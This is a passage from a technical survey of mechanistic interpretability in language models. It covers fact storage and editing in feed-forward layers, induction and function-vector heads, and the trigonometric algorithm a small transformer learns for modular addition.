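Recalling real facts is also rarely pure memorisation. The model could guess some athletes' sports from the surname alone, and names hint at where a person comes from. The researchers call such tasks "memorisation with rules of thumb" and compare them to forming English plurals, where adding "s" usually works but exceptions such as "children" have to be memorised. An explanation of such a task can describe the rule of thumb but can only list the exceptions.

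For arbitrary facts, then, a search for an algorithm may find only "look up the name". The result also gives little support to the view that single neurons act as memory cells. The five layers act as a lookup table, but nobody could match its rows to neurons.

### How many facts a layer can hold

Spreading facts over many cells makes them hard to read but lets the layer store many more. A layer with $4d$ cells and outputs of length $d$ can hold at most $4d$ arbitrary pairs if it works as a linear memory that returns every output exactly, because at most $4d$ lists of coefficients can be independent. But a language model's outputs can be inexact, as long as the right answer scores higher than the wrong ones.

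To see how much this helps, give each of $N$ facts a random $k_n$ and a random $v_n$, all of length one, and let $W = \sum_n v_n k_n^\top$. Looking up fact $i$ returns

$$Wk_i = v_i + \sum_{n\neq i} (k_n\cdot k_i)\, v_n .$$

The right answer scores about 1. Each of the other facts adds an error to the score of a given wrong answer. The error is the product of two random overlaps, one of size about $1/\sqrt{4d}$ and one of about $1/\sqrt d$, so it is around $1/(2d)$. Because the signs are random, $N$ errors add up to about $\sqrt N/(2d)$. The right answer scores highest as long as this total is well below 1. The number of facts $W$ can store therefore grows with $4d^2$, the number of weights in $W$, divided by a logarithmic factor that accounts for the many wrong answers.

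This calculation gives roughly 50,000 facts, about twelve per cell, for a layer as wide as those in the model that Geva and colleagues studied, which has 4,096 cells and 4.2 million weights in the second matrix. Conditions in real layers are less favourable because ReLU coefficients are never negative, so they overlap more than random vectors do, and because the model also uses the same weights for grammar and other tasks.

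Nichani and colleagues (2024) prove a similar result for a complete one-layer transformer in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*. The number of facts it can store grows in proportion to its number of parameters, again up to logarithmic factors. The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but not that large trained models use them. If large models come close to this limit, they must store most facts in combinations of cells, and looking for the few neurons behind "Dublin" would usually fail. Nanda and colleagues guessed that GPT-3 stores more facts than it has neurons (4.7 million). Their own experiment covered 1,500 facts and about 50,000 neurons, so it couldn't test the limit.

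### Editing in 2025 and 2026

ROME is still in use, though often without the tracing that motivated it. *CounterMoral* (2026) uses ROME to edit moral judgements in GPT-2 XL and takes the default layer from a software library. This shortcut is reasonable because Hase and colleagues found that the choice of layer mattered far more than the tracing result for an individual fact.

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) points out that any linear map can serve as an associative memory, not just those in feed-forward layers. It applies ROME to several of the linear maps in Mamba, a language model that doesn't use attention.

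An edit also leaves detectable traces in the model's weights. Every row of ROME's update is a multiple of the same vector, and *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) shows how to use this structure to identify the edited layer. The changed matrix also helps to identify the relation in the edited fact, such as "capital of".

Other recent work returns to single cells and tries to stop a model from reciting its training text. Hakimi, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models*, leave a neuron's activation alone and change its value. If $t$ is the token to suppress, $e_t$ its direction in the unembedding $E$ and $\delta$ the desired change in the value's score for it, they add

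$$\Delta v_i = \delta\,(EE^\top)^{-1} e_t .$$

This formula is the least-squares solution for changing one token's score while changing all other tokens' scores as little as possible. ROME uses a similar method to limit an edit's effect on other inputs rather than on other output tokens.

Hakimi and colleagues tested the method on 634 passages that OLMo-7B, an open model, reproduced from its training data. After at most five changes to values per passage, 24% of the passages could still be recovered in at least one of 21 attempts. The closest earlier method left 32% recoverable and needed about 75 times as many changes. The balance between suppressing a passage and preserving other behaviour varied between models and over longer series of edits.

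One example from Hakimi and colleagues uses the opening of *Pride and Prejudice*. Setting a single neuron to zero didn't stop the model from continuing the sentence, but editing the neuron's value did. The edit is stronger because its target is a contribution of the opposite sign and twenty times the original size. Although the formula produces only part of that change, the neuron can then work against other neurons that still promote the next word. Hakimi and colleagues therefore claim only to suppress the passage, not to remove it from the model.

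## Induction heads as a copying algorithm

Google DeepMind's researchers could find no shorter explanation of how a model recalls an athlete's sport than "look up the name". A stored table could not cover the task of repeating a phrase from earlier in the prompt, because a prompt can contain names that never occurred in the training text. One short rule handles every case: find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict the token that followed it. An attention head that carries out this rule is called an induction head. Induction heads have become a standard example of an algorithm inside a language model, and Barez and colleagues use them as a case study in three chapters of their survey.

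### Where a head attends and what it copies

In an attention head's output, $\sum_{j\le i} a_{ij}\,x_j W_V W_O$, the weights $a_{ij}$ come from two further matrices. Leaving out a constant scaling factor,

$$s_{ij} = (x_i W_Q)(x_j W_K)^\top = x_i\, W_{QK}\, x_j^\top, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{k\le i} e^{s_{ik}}},$$

where $W_{QK} = W_Q W_K^\top$. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that the four matrices of a head matter only through two products, $W_{QK}$ and $W_{OV} = W_V W_O$. The first product is the query-key circuit, which determines how much the head draws from each position. The second is the output-value circuit, which determines what the head takes from those positions and how it writes the result at the current one. Researchers can study the two separately, since changing $W_{OV}$ changes what a head copies but not where it attends.

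Elhage and colleagues worked with attention-only transformers of at most two layers. In a one-layer model, the stream at each position contains only the token's own embedding when the head reads it, so both circuits are tables with one entry per pair of tokens. The query-key table gives the score between any current token and any earlier one. The output-value table gives how much attending to a token changes the logit of each possible next token.

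Together the tables store "skip-trigrams", patterns of the form "A … B C". The current token B attends to an earlier A, which makes C more likely. For example, "in" could attend to "Colosseum" and raise the logit of "Rome". The only other thing a one-layer attention-only model can store is which token tends to follow which. The model is therefore a collection of stored associations, even though it has no feed-forward layers.

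### The two-head algorithm

With a second layer, a head can read what an earlier head wrote. An induction head needs a partner in an earlier layer, a previous-token head, which attends from every position to the one before it and writes down which token it found there. After this step, the stream at position $j$ contains both the token $x_j$ and a record of its predecessor, $x_{j-1}P$, where $P$ is the output-value matrix of the previous-token head. The induction head's score for position $j$ is then

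$$s_{ij} = x_i W_{QK} x_j^\top + x_i W_{QK} P^\top x_{j-1}^\top .$$

The first term compares the current token with the token at position $j$, a comparison that is irrelevant to the task. The second compares the current token with the token at position $j-1$, and training makes this term large when those two tokens match. Elhage and colleagues call this K-composition because the head computes its attention keys from the output of an earlier head.

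Take the sequence A B C A, and suppose a match contributes a score of 5 and everything else contributes 0. At position 4, the current token is A:

| Position | Token | Recorded predecessor | Score | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | none | 0 | 0.007 |
| 2 | B | A | 5 | 0.980 |
| 3 | C | B | 0 | 0.007 |
| 4 | A | C | 0 | 0.007 |

The weight at position 2 is $e^5/(e^5+3) = 148.4/151.4 = 0.98$. The output-value circuit must then copy, meaning that attending to a token raises that token's logit. If full attention to a token adds 5 to its logit, B's logit rises by 4.90, A's by 0.07 and C's by 0.03. In a vocabulary of only these three tokens, B would have a probability of about 98%.

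The same score gives a match much less weight in a long text. With one match among 1,000 positions, a score of 5 gives the match a weight of only 0.13, and the score has to rise to about 10.8 to bring the weight back to 0.98. The rule also doesn't specify which precedent to follow when two conflict. If the text contains A B and later A C, both positions match the next A equally well, and the head divides its attention between B and C.

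A one-layer model can't do this. The sequence A B C A should continue with B, and A C B A should continue with C. In the first layer, B's attention key depends on B alone, so its attention score is the same in both sequences, and so is C's. The head adds up the same contributions in a different order and gets the same output. Information about position doesn't solve the problem, because a head can learn to attend a fixed number of positions back, but the earlier A could be anywhere in the text.

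Elhage and colleagues worked out this mechanism from the weights of a two-layer model, without relying on its behaviour. In their small models, every induction head had the required matching term, and its output-value circuit had mostly positive eigenvalues, a sign that it copies. GPT-2 seems to implement the same rule in a second way, in which the first head attends to the earlier A and copies its position to the current A. The induction head then shifts that position forward by one and attends there.

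The rule does not depend on what A and B are, which is the main difference from a table of skip-trigrams. An induction head can continue a sequence of random tokens that never occurred together in training.

### Six lines of evidence

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) presents "preliminary and indirect evidence" for the hypothesis that induction heads are responsible for most in-context learning in transformers of every size. In-context learning means that a model makes better predictions by using earlier text in the prompt, without any change to its weights.

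Because they could not read the mechanism from the weights of models with feed-forward layers, they defined induction heads by behaviour. The model receives a sequence of random tokens twice, and an induction head must attend to the token that followed the current token the first time and must raise that token's logit. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) gives a current formula for the attention part. If the sequence has $N$ tokens, the score is

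$$\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{i=N+1}^{2N-1} a_{i,\,i-N+1} .$$

For the sequence A B C A B C, the score is the average of the attention from the second A to the first B and from the second B to the first C, which is 1 for a perfect induction head.

Olsson and colleagues analysed 34 models and ablated more than 50,000 heads. They measured in-context learning by how much lower the loss is on the 500th token of a text than on the 50th. In models with at least two layers, this difference was below 0.15 nats until the model had trained on about 2.5 billion tokens. It reached roughly 0.4 nats by about 5 billion tokens and stayed there for the rest of training. At 0.4 nats, the geometric mean of the probability given to the right token is about 1.5 times as high at position 500 as at position 50.

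Induction heads formed in the same window, and the training loss curve had a bump. In a passage from *Harry Potter*, the model became better at completing "Dursleys" after earlier mentions of the family. It became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first appearance of "Mrs Potter", because "Mrs" had always come before "Dursley" until then. An induction head would produce both changes. One-layer models had no bump, no induction heads and little in-context learning.

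Two things that appear together may still have a common cause. Olsson and colleagues suggested one themselves: this may be the point at which a model learns to combine heads across layers, which would make induction heads possible along with many other mechanisms. They therefore changed the architecture so that a single layer could carry out the algorithm. Each head got a trainable number $\sigma$ between 0 and 1 that mixed the attention key at each position with the one before it:

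$$k_j \;\rightarrow\; \sigma k_j + (1-\sigma)\,k_{j-1} .$$

With the previous-token head no longer necessary, one-layer models developed in-context learning, and deeper models developed it earlier than before. This supports the explanation of why one layer normally fails, but it shows only that induction is sufficient for a large improvement. Bigger models may also use other mechanisms.

Ablation provided the strongest evidence. In small attention-only models, removing the induction heads removed almost all of the in-context learning. In small models with feed-forward layers, in-context learning also fell, but part of the drop could have come from interactions between the attention and feed-forward layers. Olsson and colleagues did no ablations on their full-scale models.

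The other three arguments try to close this gap. Some induction heads in large models also perform more abstract tasks. The mechanism found in small models should help with any text that repeats itself and could naturally extend to looser matches. And the measurements look much the same in small and large models, so the simplest assumption is that the mechanism is the same. This last argument is an analogy, as Olsson and colleagues acknowledged. They rated the overall strength of their case as follows:

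| Claim | Small, attention only | Small, with feed-forward layers | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads contribute to in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They account for most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

"Medium" seems generous for the last entry. The large models had only about 15 snapshots throughout training, so a coincidence in timing is weaker evidence about them than about the small models. The claim about large models also matters most for explaining current systems, and later experiments have tested it directly.

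### Literal copying and fuzzy matching

Copying exact tokens can't account for in-context learning in general. A model that translates a sentence after seeing two examples must produce words that the prompt doesn't contain. Olsson and colleagues conjectured that induction heads in large models complete patterns of the form [A*][B*] … [A] → [B], where A* and B* only resemble A and B. These heads would still match and copy, but they would use more abstract features than token identity.

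In a 40-layer model with 13 billion parameters, for example, one head attended from a word in a French or German sentence to the corresponding place in the English version. Another handled lines such as "June grape: 1" and "blue pear: 3", where the number depended on whether the first word was a month or a colour and whether the second was an animal or a fruit. At the colon, this head placed about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the same type. With four equally common types, attention spread at random would place about 25% there.

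Both heads also scored highly for attention on repeated random tokens, at 0.85 and 0.94. But the translation head met the copying half of the definition much less well, with a copying score of only 0.20, compared with 0.89 for a head that copied literally. Olsson and colleagues suspected that its score was low because later layers had to process its output first. The examples make fuzzy induction plausible, but a few selected heads can't show how much of a large model's in-context learning works this way.

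### Function-vector heads

Few-shot prompts give a model several examples of a task and then a new case, such as "hot: cold, big: small, fast:". A model could solve this by working out the task ("give the opposite") and then applying it. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) found heads whose output represents the task in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. Researchers can average that output over many prompts for a task and add the result to the model's hidden state as it processes an unrelated prompt, and the model performs the task without seeing examples. The averaged output is called a function vector, and the heads that contribute strongly to it are called function-vector heads.

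The two kinds of head are easy to confuse. On few-shot prompts, the most influential heads in GPT-J attended to the answers in the examples, as induction heads would. But several of them did not behave like induction heads on repeated random tokens.

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 2 families, with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. To find function-vector heads, they shuffled the answers in few-shot prompts so that the examples no longer defined the task. They then replaced one head's output with its average on intact prompts and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose.

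Few of the top 2% of heads by function-vector score were also in the top 2% by induction score. The overlap was zero in seven models and 5–15% in the other five. But the typical function-vector head had a higher induction score than 90–95% of all heads, so removing the strongest induction heads may also damage function-vector heads.

Yin and Steinhardt controlled for this by ablating induction heads while leaving the top 2% of function-vector heads intact, and vice versa. They ablated between 1% and 20% of the heads and tested 19 tasks with ten examples per prompt. In models with more than a billion parameters, ablating induction heads lowered accuracy about as much as ablating random heads, while ablating function-vector heads lowered it substantially. The gap between the effects of ablating induction heads and function-vector heads widened with model size, and in the smallest model both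 kinds of head mattered about equally. The result from small models therefore did not extend to larger ones, at least for few-shot tasks.

The induction-head explanation held up somewhat better on the measure that Olsson and colleagues had used. In models with more than 345 million parameters, induction heads affected the loss difference between the 50th and 500th tokens more than function-vector heads did, although the gap shrank as the models grew. Much of the disagreement therefore comes from using one name, "in-context learning", for two abilities. Predicting the later part of a long text often involves repeating names and phrases that appeared earlier, while the few-shot tasks mostly require answers the prompt doesn't supply.

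*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) reports the same division in newer designs. It compares an ordinary transformer with one that gained layers during training and one that passes through some of its layers twice. In all three, removing function-vector heads hurt few-shot performance more than removing induction heads did. When 9% of the heads were removed, the damage from losing induction heads kept growing over a context of 4,096 tokens, while the damage from losing function-vector heads levelled off. In the grown and looped models, induction heads eventually mattered more for predicting later tokens.

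In the seven Pythia models, induction heads appeared around training step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many heads that became function-vector heads had high induction scores early on, and Yin and Steinhardt saw no head develop in the opposite direction. They suggested that induction may be a stepping stone to the more complex function-vector mechanism. Few-shot accuracy began to rise around step 1,000, long before the function-vector heads formed, so induction heads may also matter more early in training than their later ablation suggests.

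### Copying tokens and copying words

Words with several tokens are a problem for fuzzy induction. "Potatoes" may be two tokens and its French translation four, so a head that copies one token at a time can't line them up. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) looked for heads that copy a whole word at once in Llama-2-7b, Llama-3-8b, OLMo-2-7b and Pythia-6.9b.

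Their test used words such as "waxwing", which the models split into "w", "ax" and "wing". The prompt contained random tokens, the word, and the same random tokens again, and ended with a second "w". In a corrupted version, the first half contained unrelated tokens, so there was nothing to copy. Feucht and colleagues took each head's output from the position just before the second "w" in the intact prompt, patched it into the corrupted one, and measured the rise in the probability of "ax", two tokens ahead. A head that copies single tokens would promote "w" at that position, so a head that promotes "ax" there is probably copying the whole word.

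They called the highest-scoring heads concept induction heads. To find token induction heads, they replaced the words with random tokens and measured the effect on the next token. The two scores were not correlated, and few heads ranked near the top on both. Token heads attended to the next token to copy, while concept heads attended to the last token of the next word. In Llama-2-7b, the correlation between a head's copying score and its attention to that position was 0.63 for token copying and 0.44 for concept copying.

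Removing the two kinds of head impaired different tasks. Each prompt listed ten words and asked for a parallel list, such as translations or synonyms, and each task had 1,024 prompts. In Llama-2-7b, removing concept heads lowered accuracy on translation, synonyms and antonyms but did not affect copying. Removing token heads destroyed copying of nonsense tokens but left the meaning-based tasks intact. Copying ordinary English words survived both ablations, since either kind of head could do it. Results were similar in Llama-3-8b and OLMo-2-7b, but the effect of removing token heads was less clear in Pythia-6.9b.

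With 32 token heads removed, Llama-2-7b paraphrased sentences it was supposed to repeat, turning "in many cases have caught myself" into "I have caught myself many times". Llama-3-8b rewrote a Python loop as a one-line list comprehension. Feucht and colleagues compare this to the reading disorder of a patient with a brain injury who read "canary" aloud as "parrot", apparently reaching the word's meaning without its spelling.

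Concept heads also carry information that isn't specific to one language. Feucht and colleagues took the outputs of the top 80 concept heads from a prompt that translated a Spanish word into Italian, and patched them into a prompt that translated a different word from Japanese into Chinese. Llama-2-7b then tended to produce the Chinese translation of the Spanish word. Patching function-vector heads instead changed the output language but kept the word's meaning. Concept heads therefore supply the content and function-vector heads supply the task. The separation is not complete, since the strongest concept head in both Llama models was also the strongest function-vector head.

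These results support the idea that models match and copy by meaning. They give less support to the proposal that the heads that copy random tokens also do this. However, Feucht and colleagues found some heads that attended both to the next token and to the end of the next word, so the heads that Olsson and colleagues described may exist but be uncommon.

### Training with less reason to copy

An ablation shows what a finished model uses, but not what it needed to learn it, so induction heads could still be a necessary stage on the way to other abilities. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (Şahin, Feucht and colleagues, 2025) tested this by changing the training of a model with a billion parameters. Whenever two adjacent tokens repeated a pair from earlier in the same text, an induction head could have predicted the second token. The study left that token out of the loss, so the model was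 not trained to predict it. Such tokens made up 31.7% of the training tokens.

They also tested the models on prompts in which none of the examples had the right answer. Few-shot tasks often have few possible answers, so the right one may otherwise appear in an example, and a model can score well by copying it.

| Measure | Ordinary training | Copying left out of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating random tokens, step 5,000 | 93.7% | 13.3% |
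| Heads with an induction score above 80% | 12 of 128 | 1 of 128 |
| Average over 34 few-shot tasks | 20.6% | 19.5% |
| Same tasks, answer absent from the examples | 15.1% | 22.1% |

Another model, trained with the same number of tokens left out at random, repeated random tokens correctly 93.5% of the time at step 5,000. The choice of tokens, rather than their number, therefore caused the loss of copying. The model trained without the selected tokens showed no sudden transition, but it acquired the few-shot tasks at about the same time as the ordinary model. Function-vector heads still formed in it and mattered.

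This is strong evidence against the view that few-shot ability depends on the abrupt appearance of induction heads. It doesn't show that a model can do without induction altogether, because one strong induction head remained. By the end of training, the model's accuracy at repeating random tokens was 66% below the ordinary model's, a smaller gap than at step 5,000. A few induction heads may be enough for a model to go on to develop few-shot ability.

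Results also varied widely between tasks. On three tasks that involve whole sentences, the ordinary model scored 39.2% and the changed one 9.4%. When the answer no longer appeared in the examples, the ordinary model scored 4.7% and the changed one 18.1%, so most of the ordinary model's lead on these tasks came from copying. Translation accuracy was only about 4–6% for both models, so it is a poor test of ability. The main results come from one training run per condition, though a comparison at 2.8 billion parameters showed similar trends.

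Şahin and colleagues also re-examined the loss difference that supported the original hypothesis. When they restricted it to tokens that copying could not predict, the ordinary model no longer showed a sudden improvement and did not differ significantly from the changed one. The abrupt rise reported in 2022 was therefore largely a rise in copying. Olsson and colleagues had correctly linked it to induction heads, but it was a poor indicator of other kinds of in-context learning.

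### How many heads do the copying

The algorithm has held up well as an explanation of literal copying. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) tested models on artificial token sequences whose structure they had to learn from the prompt. Removing induction heads reduced the performance of models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance and made a 3-billion-parameter model much worse. Removing the same number of randomly chosen heads had little or no effect.

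Copying is less neatly divided among heads than the two-head diagram suggests. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) groups heads by the connections between their weights, then ablates whole groups and measures how much better the model predicts a block of random tokens the second time it appears. The five heads that standard tests identified as induction heads accounted for 60.8% of this gain, while the group that contained them accounted for virtually all of it. Most of the group's other heads had almost no effect when removed alone. This redundancy makes single ablations misleading. The finding held in six models from GPT-2 small to Pythia-2.8B, but in the larger ones the group could include more than half of a layer's heads, so it only roughly identifies which heads do the copying.

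*Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) gives models with 1.7 billion parameters a component that can copy directly from the context. These models developed only 4 induction heads, compared with 13–15 in ordinary models, and copied random sequences better. Fewer induction heads formed when another component could do the copying, which is good evidence that ordinary models use induction heads to copy.

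### Why the mechanism appears suddenly

No step of the algorithm seems useful without the others. A previous-token record helps only if a later head reads it, and a matching head has nothing to match without those records. So it is not obvious how gradual training could find the combination, or why it would then appear so fast. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) answers this question for a simplified transformer. Others have studied the same problem by treating the weights as associative memories.

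In the task, the model sees $N$ pairs of an item and a label, then one of the items again, and must output its label. All items and labels are random vectors, so the model cannot memorise the answers. It has two attention layers with one head each and no feed-forward layers. Each layer's output goes into new coordinates instead of being added to the existing stream, so different pieces of information don't overlap. With vectors of length $D$, the model has $28D^2$ weights.

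Muşat and colleagues prove that training nevertheless changes only 19 independent numbers, whatever $D$ and $N$ are. The proof uses symmetry. Rotating all the items, or all the labels, leaves the data the same on average, so the average gradient is also unchanged. A matrix that no rotation changes is a multiple of the identity matrix. If the weights start at zero, each block can therefore only become a multiple of the identity, of a fixed matrix that links an item's position to its label's position, or of a sum of the two. There are 3 such multiples in the first attention layer, 12 in the second and 4 in the output.

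In experiments, only three of the 19 numbers ended up large, and together they form an induction head:

- $\alpha$ makes each label attend to the item before it.
- $\beta$ makes the repeated item attend to the label that recorded the same item.
- $\gamma$ makes the model output that label.

When Muşat and colleagues allowed only these three numbers to change, the induction head formed in nearly the same way and slightly faster. This part was observed, not proved, but it shows that the other 16 numbers didn't need to change for the head to form.

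The three grow in sequence, first $\gamma$, then $\beta$, then $\alpha$. Before training, each head averages everything it can attend to. This average contains the right label, diluted by a factor of about $N$, so outputting it is slightly better than outputting nothing. This makes $\gamma$ grow, in a time proportional to $N$. Matching then becomes useful, because each label's average contains its own item, also diluted by about $N$. The two dilutions together make the gradient for $\beta$ proportional to $1/N^2$, so $\beta$ takes a time proportional to $N^2$ to grow. Once $\beta$ and $\gamma$ have grown, a sharper record of the preceding item improves the answer greatly, so $\alpha$ grows fast and completes the induction head.

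The total time therefore grows with the square of the context length, so a context with twice as many pairs takes about four times as long. The loss drops suddenly because most of this time passes while the signals are still faint. The proof of the timing makes further assumptions, including that all vectors are perpendicular and that the question always concerns the last pair. Experiments on the simplified model agreed with the predicted growth.

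None of this predicts when induction heads appear in a language model. Natural text repeats words in clusters, which Muşat and colleagues suggest may shorten the effective context and speed up learning. Language models may also learn the steps in a different order. In the simplified task, attending to the previous position is useful only for induction, so it is learned last. Şahin and colleagues point out that recording the previous token is also useful to language models for other purposes, such as assembling words from pieces. When they inserted the output of an early layer with a previous-token head into a randomly initialised model, the highest induction score among its later heads rose from 0.076 to 0.122 without any training. A language model may therefore learn the first half of the algorithm before there is any pressure to copy.

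## The trigonometric algorithm for modular addition

Modular addition means adding two whole numbers and keeping the remainder after division by a fixed number, as people do with the hours on a clock. If the fixed number is 113, then 50 + 40 gives 90, but 60 + 70 gives 17, because 130 is 17 more than 113. The answer may not appear in the input, so a model can't rely on copying a token from the prompt, as an induction head does, and has to remember the answer or compute it.

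In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on this task and worked out from its weights how it reaches the answer. The model reads the tokens $a$, $b$ and an equals sign. At the equals sign, it outputs a logit for each possible answer $c$ from 0 to 112. It has four attention heads, a feed-forward layer with 512 ReLU neurons and a residual stream of width 128, for a total of about 226,000 weights. It was trained on a random 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 input pairs.

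Accuracy on the training pairs soon reached 100%, while accuracy on the other pairs stayed low. After around 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data), accuracy on the other pairs also rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this grokking, a sudden rise in test accuracy long after a network has fitted its training data. Power and colleagues first reported it in 2022, in two-layer transformers trained on several small algorithmic tasks. Beckmann and Queloz (2025) write in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* that one researcher discovered it after forgetting to stop a training run before a vacation.

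A table of memorised pairs would explain the perfect training accuracy but not the later success on pairs that the table doesn't contain.

### Addition as rotation

For a frequency $k$, the model places each number $a$ on a circle at the angle $wa$, where $w = 2\pi k/113$. Adding $b$ rotates the point by a further $wb$. Since 113 steps of $w$ make exactly $k$ full turns, numbers that differ by 113, such as 130 and 17, land on the same point. The rotation therefore gives the sum modulo 113.

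The coordinates of the point for $a$ are $\cos(wa)$ and $\sin(wa)$. Two identities from school trigonometry give the coordinates of the sum:

$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb),$$
$$\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin(wa)\cos(wb) + \cos(wa)\sin(wb).$$

The same kind of identity compares the sum with a candidate answer $c$:

$$\cos(w(a+b-c)) = \cos(w(a+b))\cos(wc) + \sin(w(a+b))\sin(wc).$$

This score reaches its maximum of 1 when $a+b-c$ is a multiple of 113, which is true only of the right answer. The model computes the score at several frequencies and adds the results up. The work divides among its components as follows:

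| Step | Result | Component |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sine and cosine of $wa$ and $wb$ | Embedding |
| 2 | Sine and cosine of $w(a+b)$ | Attention and feed-forward neurons |
| 3 | Sum of $\cos(w(a+b-c))$ over the frequencies, for every $c$ | Output weights of the neurons, followed by the unembedding |

The third step needs no further non-linearity because, for a given $c$, $\cos(wc)$ and $\sin(wc)$ are constants that can be stored in the weights. Nanda and colleagues multiplied the second matrix of the feed-forward layer by the unembedding to get a single matrix, $W_L$, that maps neuron activations directly to logits. This leaves out the direct path around the feed-forward layer, but removing that path didn't change the model's accuracy.

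### Three plus five, modulo seven

A smaller modulus makes the steps easy to follow. Take $p=7$, $a=3$ and $b=5$, so that the right answer is 8 − 7 = 1. At frequency 1, each step is a seventh of a turn, or 51.4 degrees. The embedding gives

$$\cos(3w) = -0.90,\quad \sin(3w) = 0.43,\quad \cos(5w) = -0.22,\quad \sin(5w) = -0.97 .$$

The first two identities give $0.20 + 0.42 = 0.62$ for the cosine of the sum and $-0.10 + 0.88 = 0.78$ for its sine. These are the coordinates of the number 1 on the circle. Comparing them with every candidate gives the first row of the table, and repeating the calculation at frequency 2 gives the second.

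| Candidate $c$ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency 1 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |
| Frequency 2 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 | −0.90 |
| Sum | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 | −1.12 |

One frequency is enough to put the right answer first, but other answers are close behind: 0 and 2 at frequency 1, and 4 and 5 at frequency 2. Only the right answer scores highly at both frequencies, so adding the two rows widens its lead from 0.38 to 1.60.

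With 113 candidates and a single frequency, some wrong answer always scores 0.9985, barely below the right answer's 1. To make the right answer 100 times as probable as that one, the model would have to multiply the scores by about 3,000, which takes large weights. Weight decay works against this by shrinking every weight slightly at each training step.

The main model that Nanda and colleagues studied used frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. An answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998 at frequency 14 but −0.99 at frequency 35. An answer that is off by 16 scores 0.99 and 0.96 at those two frequencies but −0.65 at frequency 52. If all five frequencies had equal weight, the right answer would score 5 and the best wrong answer about 2.6. Multiplying the scores by 2 would then be enough to produce the same factor of 100.

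### How attention and ReLU multiply

Step 2 is the difficult step because it multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input. A matrix can only add its inputs with fixed weights, but attention can multiply because a head's attention weights and the vectors they scale both come from the input.

At the equals sign, each head divides nearly all its attention between $a$ and $b$. Nanda and colleagues found that the share $A$ that goes to $a$ closely follows the formula

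$$A = \tfrac12 + \alpha\,(\cos(wa)-\cos(wb)) + \beta\,(\sin(wa)-\sin(wb)),$$

with one frequency per head. The formula explained between 97.9% and 99.1% of the variance in each head's attention. If $v(a)$ is what the head would copy from $a$ at full attention, its output is $A\,v(a) + (1-A)\,v(b)$. For the simple case of $\beta=0$ and $v(a)=\cos(wa)$, this becomes

$$\tfrac12(\cos(wa)+\cos(wb)) + \alpha\,(\cos(wa)-\cos(wb))^2 .$$

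Expanding the square yields $-2\alpha\cos(wa)\cos(wb)$, one of the products the algorithm needs, along with two squared terms that later weights have to cancel.

Only two of the four heads multiply in this way, one at frequency 35 and one at frequency 52. The other two have opposite attention patterns and copy nearly the same information, so together they add the embeddings of $a$ and $b$ at all five frequencies. At the remaining three frequencies, the ReLU neurons have to do the multiplication.

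A ReLU is the sum of a linear part and an absolute-value part, $\text{ReLU}(x) = \tfrac12 x + \tfrac12|x|$. The linear part can't multiply. The absolute-value part is the same for $x$ and $-x$, as a square is, and squares can be used to compute products exactly, since $(u+v)^2-(u-v)^2 = 4uv$. With absolute values in place of squares, $\tfrac12(|u+v|-|u-v|)$ equals the smaller of $|u|$ and $|v|$, with the sign of the product. In the example with $p=7$, this gives 0.22 and −0.43 for the two products in the cosine identity, compared with true values of 0.20 and −0.42. The approximation is worse when both numbers are moderate in size. For example, it gives 0.5 for the product of 0.5 and 0.5, which is 0.25. A network can reduce such errors by combining many neurons with different weights.

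He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, confirmed that the network relies on the second part. They trained a network with 512 ReLU neurons and no attention on addition modulo 23, then replaced the ReLU with other functions without retraining. With $|x|$, $x^2$ or $x^4$, the network still got every answer right. With $x$ or $x^3$, which change sign when $x$ does, accuracy fell to about 4%, the rate expected from guessing among 23 answers.

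The 2023 paper didn't explain how the neurons combine their approximations. Nanda and colleagues wrote that they had fully reverse engineered the algorithm, but Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, objected that they had described what goes into the feed-forward layer and what comes out, and had left the layer itself as a black box. Yip and colleagues filled the gap for a related model with $p=59$, whose attention stays fixed at one half for each number. The neurons then receive

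$$\tfrac12(\cos(wa)+\cos(wb)) = \cos\!\big(\tfrac{w}{2}(a-b)\big)\,\cos\!\big(\tfrac{w}{2}(a+b)\big)$$

and the matching expression with sines. The sum $a+b$ already appears, but at half the required frequency.

The ReLU doubles the frequency. Its response to a cosine wave is itself a sum of waves:

$$\text{ReLU}(\cos\theta) = \frac1\pi + \frac12\cos\theta + \frac{2}{3\pi}\cos 2\theta - \dots$$

The third term has the frequency the model needs. To isolate it, the neurons read the input at different phases, that is, from different starting points on the circle. A neuron that reads at phase $\phi$ writes its output at phase $2\phi$. When the phases spread evenly around the circle, the unwanted terms cancel in the sum over neurons and the doubled wave remains. As the number of neurons grows, the sum approaches an integral:

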